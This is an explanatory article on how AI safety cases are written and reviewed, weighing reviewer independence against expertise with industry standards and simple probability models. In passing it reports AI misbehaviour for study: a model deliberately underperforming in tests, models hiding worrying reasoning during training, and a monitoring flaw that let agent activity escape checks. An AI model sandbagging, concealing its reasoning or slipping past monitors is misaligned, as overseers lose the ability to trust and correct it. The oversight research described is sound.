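# Independence and expertise in the review of AI safety cases

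## Safety cases and the people who review them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have written them for decades, often because regulators will not license an installation without one. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are newer to the practice. Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward).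 The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which assess the risks of its models and serve much of the same purpose.

Someone other than the author has to check a safety case, and the right person is hard to find because the people who know a model best usually work for the company that built it.

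### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, since the reader is to assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A safety case has to explain why the developer's tests and practices give enough reason to expect an acceptable outcome, so listing the tests or showing that the developer followed good practice is not enough.

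For example, suppose a developer wants to release a new model and argue that it cannot give serious help with cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines such an argument.

A safety case's scope sets the conditions under which its argument holds: what the model is, who can use it and how, which safeguards are running, and how long the conclusion remains valid. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free account can use the model over the internet, and the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software. If gains exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

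The objective defines "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues give a numerical example in which a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches one in ten million per year. Goemans and colleagues use a verbal objective instead, "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical threshold for frontier AI. Their choice is candid, but it leaves the reviewer much to interpret.

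The arguments break the objective into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. In the cyber example, the developer separates familiar kinds of attack from novel ones. For the familiar kinds, it lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target, and begins with those that demand the least skill. In one, a person without technical training uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer picks "capture-the-flag" exercises as proxy tasks, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The developer ends with the quite narrow claim that a non-expert using the AI model scores lower on these exercises than a cybersecurity apprentice.

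The evidence is whatever supports these low-level claims. It includes the scores, experiments on how well people do with only an internet search, expert opinion on whether the exercises resemble real attacks, and records of how hard the evaluators tried to get the model's best performance.

Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or the step that leads to it. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose exercises that the model happens to do badly on. A hostile state might use a private collection of software vulnerabilities to train the model to a level of ability that the developer never saw. A future model might deliberately underperform in tests.

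This line of reasoning is an inability argument, which works only for a model that really is weak at hacking. Buhl and colleagues expected that developers would eventually be unable to rely on it. A developer whose model has dangerous capabilities must argue instead that safeguards contain them or that the model will not use them. In 2024 there were no well-established methods for supporting either claim.

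### From author to decision

Buhl and colleagues describe three stages. The developer produces the safety case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and the case and the reviewer's findings go to the decision-maker. Inside a company, a dedicated team might write the case, a separate team approve it, and senior management decide whether to release the model. Under regulation, one body sometimes both reviews the case and makes the decision, as when a nuclear regulator examines a safety case and grants or refuses the licence.

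Companies have started to build versions of this. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI lists safety cases among its new processes and requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before the public can. The company's Safety Advisory Group may help review these determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves open how often either body looks at a particular model.

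The middle stage matters more than the diagram suggests. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that the executives who decide on deployment may have a limited technical background. Such an executive cannot tell whether the capture-the-flag exercises were hard enough or whether the evaluators gave the model the right tools, and so in practice relies on the reviewer's judgment.

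### What a reviewer has to do

Part of the reviewer's work is to check whether the smaller claims, if true, would establish the larger one. In the cyber example, a model's failure on two sets of exercises shows little about infrastructure attacks unless performance on those exercises predicts success at real attacks, and the developer has to defend that link separately. The reviewer must also decide whether the assumptions in the scope are reasonable and whether any objectives the developer chose for itself are good ones.

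The reviewer must also judge how strongly the evidence supports the claim. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) do this by asking whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. For a claim C and evidence E, this means comparing P(E | C) with P(E | not C). For example, if a model fails every hacking exercise even though the evaluators tried hard to help it succeed, the failure is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a model capable of hacking would probably have solved some of the exercises. If the evaluators tried only one prompt, a capable model might well have failed too, so the two probabilities are close together and the evidence is weak. The reviewers of the DeepMind case graded the evidence in words because they found the estimates needed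 for numbers too subjective. They judged that it gave moderate support to claims about the particular tests and only weak support to the claims about deployment that DeepMind needed.

Small doubts also add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues took a fragment of the cyber case with seven elements, all of which had to hold, and calculated that one must be about 99.3 per cent sure of each to be 95 per cent sure of the whole, because 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. The calculation assumes that the elements are independent, and several separate arguments for one claim could give a developer more confidence in it. Even so, a reviewer who finds every step "fairly convincing" cannot infer from that alone that the conclusion is fairly convincing.

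Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to verify selected pieces of evidence, for instance by rerunning some of the capability tests, because reviewers can't tell whether the reported results are right just by reading them. To do this, reviewers need access to the model and the skill to test it.

A reviewer's hardest task is to notice what a safety case leaves out. The reviewer can look for defeaters one claim at a time, independently list the ways the system could cause harm, or build a counter-case, an argument that the system is not safe. Barrett, Fox and colleagues report that outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. They say someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. This is one practitioner's recollection, but it shows the kind of gap an author can miss. *A Taxonomy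 of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which deals with physical systems such as drones, warns that without a systematic process, confirmation bias and reviewers' uneven expertise can make the search superficial.

A single round of comments on the DeepMind safety case took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months.

### Why AI developers depend more on review

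In mature industries, much of the judgement is already written into standards. ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software specify how much assurance work a given level of risk demands. Barrett, Fox and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent, so developers must decide for themselves how much is enough. Experts also disagree about how much assurance existing tests provide, and Buhl and colleagues expected that disagreement to grow as systems become more capable. They concluded that review of AI safety cases may be more subjective than usual.

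The disagreement extends to the form of the safety case. Goemans and colleagues support their claim about novel cyberattacks directly with evidence that the developer monitors for new attacks and has procedures for responding. Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, object that this skips the argument that should connect the evidence to the claim. They also criticize much AI work for treating the safety case as a justification written just before release, whereas authors in older industries begin it during design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Two competent reviewers, one from each tradition, could reach different verdicts on the same safety case. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion.

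Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and give more weight to evidence for what one already believes, makes matters worse. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call it a natural concern with assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases, because the people writing them are building a case in support of the system. Barrett, Fox and colleagues connect it with motivated reasoning. Psychologists distinguish reasoning to get the right answer from reasoning towards a particular answer, and someone writing a safety case can easily slide into the second. Without any dishonesty, a team that believes its model is harmless may pick hacking exercises that are unlikely to reveal the dangerous skill, accept the low scores without a second look, and never feel that it has made a choice. Money can push in the same direction, but the bias would remain without it.

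Their remedy is to divide the work as in a criminal trial. The developer argues for safety as strongly as it can, a challenger tries to break the argument, and the two sides' biases largely cancel out. The comparison is a good one, but a prosecutor who has not seen the file, or who received it that morning, does little to balance a well-prepared defence. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider competent and diligent outside reviewers a good protection against confirmation bias, but add that such reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, mostly towards the end.

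### Independence against expertise

The author's bias is a reason to want a reviewer who is independent of the author's methods, management and money, and free of the author's control over what the reviewer may say. The reviewer also needs expertise because, without a settled method, he or she has to rely on knowledge of the model, the risk and how safety arguments are built.

Buhl and colleagues suggested in October 2024 that a company may struggle to find reviewers who are both independent and expert. They wrote that more independent reviewers, such as an ethics board, "may have less time and less hands-on expertise with frontier AI models" than less independent ones, such as an internal safety team. They expected this but had not measured how many hours such boards spend on a case, how much their members know about models, or which of the two groups finds more errors. A lack of time and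 a lack of expertise also need not go together, since a board of leading experts could still be short of time. Buhl and colleagues did not think the trade-off was inescapable, because outside organisations might help with capacity, gaps in expertise and independence all at once if enough of them came to exist.

The possible reviewers differ in what they know and whom they answer to. An internal safety team consists of employees whose daily work is to test the company's models and reduce their risks. An ethics board, usually part-time and with outside members, advises or decides on the company's riskier choices, and a committee of the board of directors can play a similar role. Internal audit checks how the company manages risk and reports to the directors rather than to the managers it checks. The three lines model, a common scheme for dividing these duties, treats internal audit as a separate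 line. Outside reviewers of a finished case work from what the developer publishes or agrees to show them, as the team that examined DeepMind's case did. Embedded evaluators belong to an outside organisation but work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. OpenAI began trying this arrangement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026, when it announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

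## The parts of reviewer independence and reviewer expertise

Engineers who check software for spacecraft and weapons split independence into parts, because a reviewer can be free of the developer in one respect and tied to it in another. For example, the safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and not to the Space Shuttle programme, but the programme paid for part of the office's checking. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) classed the office as managerially independent and financially dependent.

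### Four kinds of independence

The standard definitions of independence come from IEEE 1012, which covers software verification and validation, which means checking that software meets its specification and does what its users need. IEEE, an engineering association, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence in an annex to the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005). The current edition is IEEE (2025).

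A technically independent reviewer took no part in building the system, forms their own view of the problem, and uses separate tools. If a separate tool would cost too much, the reviewer may share the developer's, but must first test it for faults that could hide faults in the software. Shared tools can also mislead a reviewer of an AI model. Suppose the developer's testing software cuts off the model's answers too early and records failures on hacking exercises that the model would have solved. A reviewer who reruns the exercises with the same software will get the same low scores and take them as confirmation. NASA says that new methods, tools and perspectives reveal problems in large systems, and that such problems turned up in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operation, despite the work of its best engineers.

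Managerial independence means that the reviewer belongs to a separate organisation and decides what to examine, how and when to examine it, and which problems to pursue. The reviewer reports findings to the developers and their managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first. A reviewer whom an AI developer asks only about biological weapons therefore lacks managerial independence, even if the reviewer can answer that question freely.

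In IEEE 1012, financial independence concerns who controls the review's budget. If the development team does, it can divert the money when the project runs late, leaving the review half-finished. For AI companies, the definition also needs to cover shares in the developer, which employees and advisers often hold. A reviewer with shares may lose money when a critical review delays a release, even if somebody else controls the budget.

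IEEE 1012 also leaves out freedom to publish, probably because it was written for a different kind of project. In the strictest arrangement, a customer commissions the software, and the reviewer reports to a part of the customer's organisation that took no part in development. For the Trident submarine programme, the US Navy had one of its laboratories write software and another check it. A frontier AI developer usually has no such customer. The company commissions the model, builds it and decides whether to release it, so a reviewer who is free to say anything to the executives may still be reporting only to people with a stake in the release. If the reviewer can publish, regulators and the public can act on a finding that the executives ignore. Developers might restrict publication to different degrees, from removing only security-sensitive details to requiring approval of the whole text.

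### The five arrangements in IEEE 1012

IEEE describes five common ways to organise a review and grades each for technical, managerial and financial independence.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation that does not report to the developers | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor, which also does some or all of the development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
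| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who work beside their colleagues and mainly check that they follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations and standards generally require the classical form where a software error could kill people. The other forms remain in use because they have advantages. Integrated reviewers see unfinished work and can give rapid feedback, though they may absorb the developers' assumptions. Internal reviewers already know the system. The National Research Council reports that, in the US Air Force's experience, findings took longer to reach the developers when reviewers were further removed from daily work.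 It also warns that embedded reviewers may approve a faulty group decision without noticing that they have done so.

The grades are matters of judgement. IEEE counts the modified form as financially independent because the reviewers have a separate budget. The National Research Council considers reviewers under the same form to have only a measure of independence, because they take both money and direction from the organisation that directs the developers. IEEE's grade seems generous, since a separate budget gives reviewers little protection if a manager they share with the developers sets next year's.

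The word "embedded" causes confusion because it is used in two senses. In IEEE 1012, it describes employees of the developer who have hardly any independence. The embedded evaluators whom OpenAI began to admit in 2026 work for outside organisations, so they are closer to IEEE's integrated form.

### How standards match independence to harm

Several industries increase the required independence with the harm that a failure could do. The best-known scheme is in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure climbs too high. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* sets out who may then assess the system:

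- SIL 1 requires an independent person.
- SIL 2 requires an independent person, and preferably an independent department.
- SIL 3 requires an independent department, and preferably an independent organisation.
- SIL 4 requires an independent organisation.

Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted the scheme for mining machinery and tied the levels to the severity of injuries. A SIL 1 failure might cause an injury that needs non-emergency treatment, a SIL 2 failure might cause a serious injury, and a SIL 3 failure might threaten a life. At SIL 3, they advise against relying on an independent person alone.

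These terms require less separation than they seem to. An independent person only has to be separate from the activities and direct responsibilities of the phase being assessed, and can work near the people who carried it out. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for the work. An independent organisation must have separate management and other resources, but can belong to the same company. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required...* reproduces IEC guidance to this effect, and adds that some companies have so little in-house expertise that they must look outside the company even for an independent person.

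When the standard allows either of two levels, other features of the system help decide between them. Sammarco and Fries list complexity, a novel design or technology, the lack of a standard design, inexperience with similar designs and the lack of a service history. A new frontier model has most of these features, although earlier models provide some experience. Nobody assigns SILs to frontier models, so the comparison is only an analogy. But if a developer's safety case concerns events with a thousand deaths, the analogy suggests that an independent organisation should review it.

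ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, which reflect how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how well the driver could control it. According to ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, compliance depends on an accepted safety case and, at higher ASILs, on an assessment whose required independence varies with the level. The degrees of independence run from I0 to I3. At I0, a review is recommended but not compulsory, and if the company does one, the reviewer must be someone other than the author. I1 makes that review compulsory. At I2, the reviewer must also come from outside the author's team and report to a different direct superior. At I3, the reviewer must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The condition about release authority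 would matter a great deal in an AI company, because it prevents the person who wants to release the product from having authority over the reviewer.

Even the top grades in these two schemes leave out personal shareholdings and the right to publish. They also include little about what the reviewer knows. The original edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 1998) put the minimum levels of independence in the main text and the competence of persons in an informative annex, which is guidance rather than a requirement.

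### Three kinds of expertise

A reviewer of an AI safety case may know the particular model, the risk, or how to build and attack a safety argument. Reviewers with different expertise catch different mistakes.

Someone familiar with the model knows how to get its best performance, which earlier versions behaved oddly, and which tests the team tried and abandoned. Some of this is never written down. Buhl and colleagues expect that part of the developers' knowledge is tacit and hard to pass on, even when the law requires them to share information. This knowledge also becomes outdated quickly, since a habit testers learned from one model may mislead them about the next.

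The second kind of expertise is knowledge of a particular risk area, such as biology, cybersecurity or misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a test of what a model knows about pathogens. A biologist can judge whether a high score means the model could help make a weapon or only that it understands microbiology well. A cybersecurity specialist can tell whether capture-the-flag exercises measure real attacking skill or puzzle-solving. Neither specialist can necessarily judge the other's test, and experience in biology does little to prepare someone to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities.

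A specialist in safety arguments looks at how the claims fit together. Someone who learned to do this on railways or reactors may know little about language models but still notice that two supposedly separate arguments rest on the same assumption. The Frontier Model Forum adds a related skill, evaluation science, which means designing tests and using statistics to interpret them. The two skills overlap, but many good statisticians have never seen a safety case.

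One person is unlikely to have all of this expertise, but a team can cover it if its members talk to each other. Otherwise, the biologist may assume that the engineers checked the scoring, while the engineers assume that the biologist checked the questions.

### Time and access

Reviewers need time and access to the evidence to use their expertise. Time and access are best treated as conditions separate from expertise, because even an excellent reviewer can do very little with only an afternoon and a slide deck.

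The time a review needs depends on how settled the methods are. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, estimates that an assessment of an industrial safety system typically takes one or two people a few days to prepare, followed by one or two days of visits and interviews. The assessors work from templates and checklists and only spot-check the main documents. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. The comparison is rough because the two jobs differ in scope, but an AI reviewer has no tested checklist and has to spend time deciding what to ask. Tight deadlines and budgets can also push managers to cut back independent checking just when the number of late changes calls for more of it, as the National Research Council observed.

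Access may mean documents, the model itself, internal systems or conversations with staff, and each allows a different kind of check. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a reviewer repeating a developer's test may need a nearly identical version of the model and full records, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, which are often difficult to obtain. Repeating the test can reveal errors in how the developer ran it. A reviewer who reads only the test's design can find a badly chosen question but will miss a bug that appears when the test runs.

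### Five reviewers compared

The ratings below are judgements made for this reference about typical arrangements. No one has measured them, and a company's contract or charter could change many of them.

| | Internal safety team | Ethics board | Internal audit | Outside reviewer with documents only | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical independence** | Low: often built the tests | Medium: fresh view, no tests of its own | Medium: own audit methods, no model tests | Medium: fresh view, but the developer's data | Medium: own tests, but daily contact with the developer's assumptions |
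| **Managerial independence** | Low: company managers set the work | Medium: outside the management line, but managers may set the agenda | Medium: reports to directors, inside the company | High: own employer and own questions | Medium: own employer, but the developer controls entry |
| **Financial independence** | Low: salary and often shares | Medium: company fees, usually with other income | Low: salary and perhaps shares | Medium to high: depends on whether the developer pays | Medium: depends on who funds the work |
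| **Freedom to publish** | Low: needs company approval | Low to medium: depends on the charter | Low: reports go to directors | High for public documents, lower under a confidentiality agreement | Medium: depends on the contract |
| **Knowledge of the model** | High: daily work | Low: occasional briefings | Low: knows procedures better than models | Low: only what the documents contain | Medium to high: grows with time inside |
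| **Knowledge of the risk** | Medium to high: depends on hiring | Medium: perhaps one specialist per risk | Low: mostly general training | High, if a specialist in that risk | Medium to high: depends on the organisation's field |
| **Knowledge of safety argument** | Medium: writes such arguments, often without training in them | Low: few members come from safety engineering | Medium: used to checking claims against records | High, if from safety engineering | Medium: more used to testing models |
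| **Time** | Medium: full-time, but under release deadlines | Low: part-time | Medium: full-time, but covers the whole company | Low to medium: often fits the review around other work | High: full-time while inside |
| **Access** | High: model, systems and staff | Low: papers and briefings | Medium: records and staff | Low: documents only | High: internal systems and staff |

Internal audit is the hardest to classify. Reporting to the directors gives it managerial independence within the company, but the directors may want the release as much as the managers do, and outsiders can't easily tell the directors and managers apart. An internal auditor would probably qualify under I3 in ISO 26262 but would not qualify under IEEE's classical form of independence.

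Adding up the ratings in a column would be a mistake, because a high rating in one row may not make up for a low one in another. An outside reviewer's freedom to publish does not help if the documents leave out the damaging result. An embedded evaluator may find that result, but their access is of little use if the contract forbids telling anyone except the team that produced it.

### Two hard cases

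A former employee who left the developer's safety team last year and still holds shares has a financial interest in the review's outcome, even though they look independent on paper, with a new employer and no manager at the old company. They would also pass IEEE's financial test, as long as someone else controls the review's budget. If the shares are worth $2 million and a delayed release would cut their value by 5 per cent, an honest negative review that delays the release would cost the reviewer $100,000. The shares would also lose value if the model caused a disaster, which gives the reviewer some reason to be careful, but the loss from a delay is more certain and comes sooner.

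Selling the shares would remove that conflict but leave two others. The former employee may have helped to design the tests, and so may overlook the same flaws as the people who still use them. IEC 61508's definition of an independent person would not necessarily exclude someone in this position, because it covers only responsibilities in the phase under assessment. An agreement signed on leaving might also restrict what the person can say in public. But experience at the company also makes the former employee unusually useful, at least until the company's models change too much. A sensible compromise is to let the former employee tell the reviewers where to look, and to have someone who owns no shares and had no part in the tests write the verdict.

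An academic virologist with no access to the model presents the opposite problem. A university pays the virologist's salary, the virologist chooses the questions, and nobody at the company can stop publication. The virologist also knows the risk better than most of the safety team, and could show from the documents alone that the developer's questions omit the hardest step in producing a pathogen. That would be enough to undermine the claim that the model cannot help produce one.

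If the virologist finds nothing wrong, the developer has learned much less. The scores may be wrong even if the questions are good, because the testers used weak prompts or the scoring software rejected correct answers. Someone who reviews only documents can refute a safety case but can only partly confirm it, so a company that advertises the virologist's approval is claiming more than the virologist could have checked. Access to the model would let the virologist check more, but would require time and probably an engineer's help. The developer might also ask for a confidentiality agreement in return, which would limit what the virologist could publish.

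## Why independent reviewers tend to know less and have less time

The former employee with shares and the virologist without access have opposite weaknesses. Both are fairly typical, because the work that teaches people the most about a frontier model also ties them to the company that built it.

### Why distance costs knowledge

According to *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (2026), the people who build and use a system learn what it can do, and where it remains limited, from its unexpected successes and failures. A tester at the developer who has watched a model fail a hacking exercise twenty times and then solve it after a small change to its tools knows that a single failure proves little. She may never write this down, because she has to move on to the next exercise, and the safety case will probably include only the final score.

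*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that shows how much inside knowledge can matter. In March 2026 an evaluator from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic and examined how the company monitors its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Changing one setting made the company's software mislabel the agents' activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A reviewer with only a description of the monitors, even an accurate one, would have had little chance of finding it.

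Staff also see a model during training, whereas outsiders usually test the finished version. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model wrote about being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. Charnock and colleagues warn that a worrying behaviour can grow during training and then become hidden, because the model stops writing out its reasoning or learns to word it innocently. Someone who tests only the released model may not detect the behaviour.

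Secrecy keeps outside reviewers from catching up with developers. Most of them work through an API, which lets them send prompts to the model and read its answers. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), testing outputs alone is not enough for a rigorous safety assessment, and studies suggest that it misses risks. Evaluators may also need to see the training data, information about how people use the model, or the model's internal workings.

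Developers have legitimate reasons to refuse some of this. A thief who stole an outside evaluator's login details might be able to copy the model or remove its safety controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, because publishing them could help people do so. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is refusing for reasons like these or because it is convenient.

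Secrecy also takes up reviewers' time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification before the project and comments on a draft near the end. They therefore spent part of their four person-months working out how the system might cause harm and how to describe the system itself, which DeepMind may already have done. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before going further.

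Few people have the skills to review AI safety cases. Buhl and colleagues expect expertise to be concentrated in frontier AI companies, because building frontier models takes scarce specialists and a lot of money and computing power. They add that a regulator may have to pay unusually high salaries to attract people from the private sector. If a company or regulator excludes everyone who works, has worked or hopes to work for a developer, few candidates will remain. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues consider a blanket ban on people with past connections impractical and undesirable.

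Outsiders with the right skills may still get little practice. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no record shows that Kenya ran the models. Adan and colleagues note that Kenya might have been able to repeat the tests alone. But people who design questions for others to run get fewer chances to learn how a model behaves, and a developer may later cite their inexperience as a reason to give them less access.

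Members of an ethics board usually have another job. This helps to make them independent, because they do not need the company's fees to live on, but it also takes up most of their week, which leaves them short of time for the board. For example, a member who gives the company two days a month has 24 days a year, compared with roughly 220 for a full-time employee, to cover every model and everything else on the agenda.

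Full-time evaluators run short of time too, because few organisations can do the work and each new assignment takes staff from another. Agreed end dates can also cut an investigation short. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated an incident at OpenAI in 2026, they planned to spend two days there and needed six. OpenAI agreed to the extra visits, but evaluators who cannot count on an extension have a reason not to pursue surprising findings.

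Meanwhile, the system keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it, or as people start using it differently. Employees hear about many of these changes because they or their colleagues make them, while an outsider first has to discover that something has changed. If a reviewer takes six weeks to learn a system that the company overhauls every eight, the reviewer has two weeks to use that knowledge before the next overhaul.

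### Why closeness costs independence

METR's visit to Anthropic also shows that insiders can miss problems. Anthropic's engineers knew their own infrastructure better than any visitor could, yet METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Confirmation bias may be part of the reason, and colleagues who attended the same meetings are likely to share that bias.

Brundage and colleagues connect this with groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to suppress doubts and explain away warnings together. A team member may privately suspect that the hacking exercises are too easy, notice that nobody else seems worried, and conclude that the suspicion is wrong. If several others reason the same way, the team's agreement is closer to one judgement than to the five or six separate ones it appears to be.

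Pay and shares add a personal interest, and they affect some outsiders too. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that evaluators often recruit from AI companies, whose former staff may hold shares they cannot yet sell. An evaluator may also depend on one company for most of its contracts, or have staff who hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing in which similar incentives biased findings towards what managers wanted.

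Loyalty can do similar damage even when no money is involved. A reviewer who says that a test was badly designed is criticising its designer, whose help they may need the next day. Charnock and colleagues suggest replacing evaluators from time to time so that they do not grow too close to the staff. They admit that each replacement has to learn the developer's systems from scratch, so the company loses some of the knowledge for which it brought the evaluator in. Deciding how long an evaluator should stay therefore involves a trade-off between independence and expertise.

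Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a model too early so that the company can meet its release schedule. An employee who reports a flaw causes a delay that everyone can see, but nobody sees an accident that the report prevents. If the flaw turns out to be harmless, the employee has held up colleagues for nothing. A nervous reviewer can avoid this position without lying by asking a narrower question, such as whether the model passed the planned tests, and answering it truthfully.

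Outside evaluators still face some of these pressures. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work about researchers who rely on the technology industry for computing power and data. Such researchers may avoid findings that could jeopardise their future access, even if nobody censors them. An outside evaluator whose access the developer can cancel is in a similar position. Adan and colleagues therefore hold that independent evaluation requires both freedom of judgement and the ability to run tests, repeat them and continue the work over time. In the African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access were at most partly independent.

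### A model of catching a flaw

A simple calculation shows how knowledge and independence combine. All the numbers in this model and the next are invented.

Suppose a safety case contains a serious flaw. A reviewer catches it only by noticing it and then reporting it to someone who can act, so

P(catch) = P(notice) × P(report, having noticed).

Suppose an insider who knows the model well notices a flaw with probability 0.8 but, because of job pressures, reports a noticed flaw with probability only 0.6. The probability that the insider both notices and reports the flaw is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. An outsider notices the flaw with probability 0.4 and reports it, once noticed, with probability 0.95, for a combined probability of 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. In this example, the insider is the better single reviewer.

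If the two reviewers work independently, they both miss the flaw with probability 0.52 × 0.62, or about 0.32. At least one of them catches it with probability of about 0.68, compared with 0.48 and 0.38 for each reviewer alone.

The two reviewers fail for different reasons, so they need different help. The insider misses 20 per cent of flaws and keeps quiet about another 32 per cent, while the outsider misses 60 per cent and keeps quiet about only 2 per cent. Stronger guarantees of free speech would therefore do almost nothing to help this outsider, who needs access and time. Protection from retaliation could help the insider a great deal. If it raised the probability that the insider reports a known flaw from 0.6 to 0.9, the insider alone would catch 72 per cent of flaws, more than both reviewers together caught before.

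The figure of 0.68 depends on the two reviewers' failures being independent. Suppose instead that the outsider works from the insider's notes and can notice only flaws that the insider has also noticed. The outsider still notices 40 per cent of all flaws, but the pair's chance of catching a flaw falls to 0.63. In the extreme case, the outsider catches only flaws that the insider would have reported anyway, so the second review adds nothing and the chance falls to 0.48.

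Contact between the reviewers can also help. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell visiting evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management. Suppose the insider privately shares with the outsider half of the flaws he or she is afraid to report, and the outsider reports these as reliably as any others. If the two otherwise work independently, their chance of catching a flaw rises from 0.68 to about 0.77.

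### A model of estimating a risk

Reviewers often have to judge how large a risk is, and their errors can be small or large. Suppose two reviewers estimate the yearly chance that a model will cause a serious accident, using a scale on which each unit is a tenfold change. An estimate 0.5 units too low puts the risk at about a third of its true size.

Two quantities describe each reviewer's errors. Bias is the average error, which remains however many times the reviewer repeats the exercise. The standard deviation measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average, and its square is the variance. The usual measure of overall accuracy combines them:

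mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The insider has a bias of −0.5, because everyone on the team tends to think the model is safer than it is, and a standard deviation of 0.3. The error is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. The outsider has no bias but knows much less, and has a standard deviation of 0.8. The error is 0 + 0.64 = 0.64. So the insider is more accurate, at least by this measure.

If the decision-maker takes the plain average of the two estimates, the bias halves to −0.25. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the variance of the average is (0.09 + 0.64) / 4, or about 0.18. The mean squared error is then about 0.25, lower than either reviewer's.

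The result changes if the outsider learns about the model only from the insider. The outsider may then inherit the insider's bias, and the remaining errors will tend to go in the same direction because both reviewers rely on the same information. Let the correlation between those errors be 0.8, where 0 means that they have no linear relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step. The variance of the average becomes

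(0.09 + 0.64 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8) / 4 ≈ 0.28.

With the full bias of −0.5 added back, the mean squared error is about 0.53, so the decision-maker would have done better to ask only the insider.

| Estimate used | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider alone | −0.5 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Outsider alone, unbiased | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Average, independent errors | −0.25 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
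| Average, errors correlated at 0.8, outsider still unbiased | −0.25 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average, outsider inherits the bias, errors otherwise independent | −0.5 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Average, inherited bias and correlation of 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

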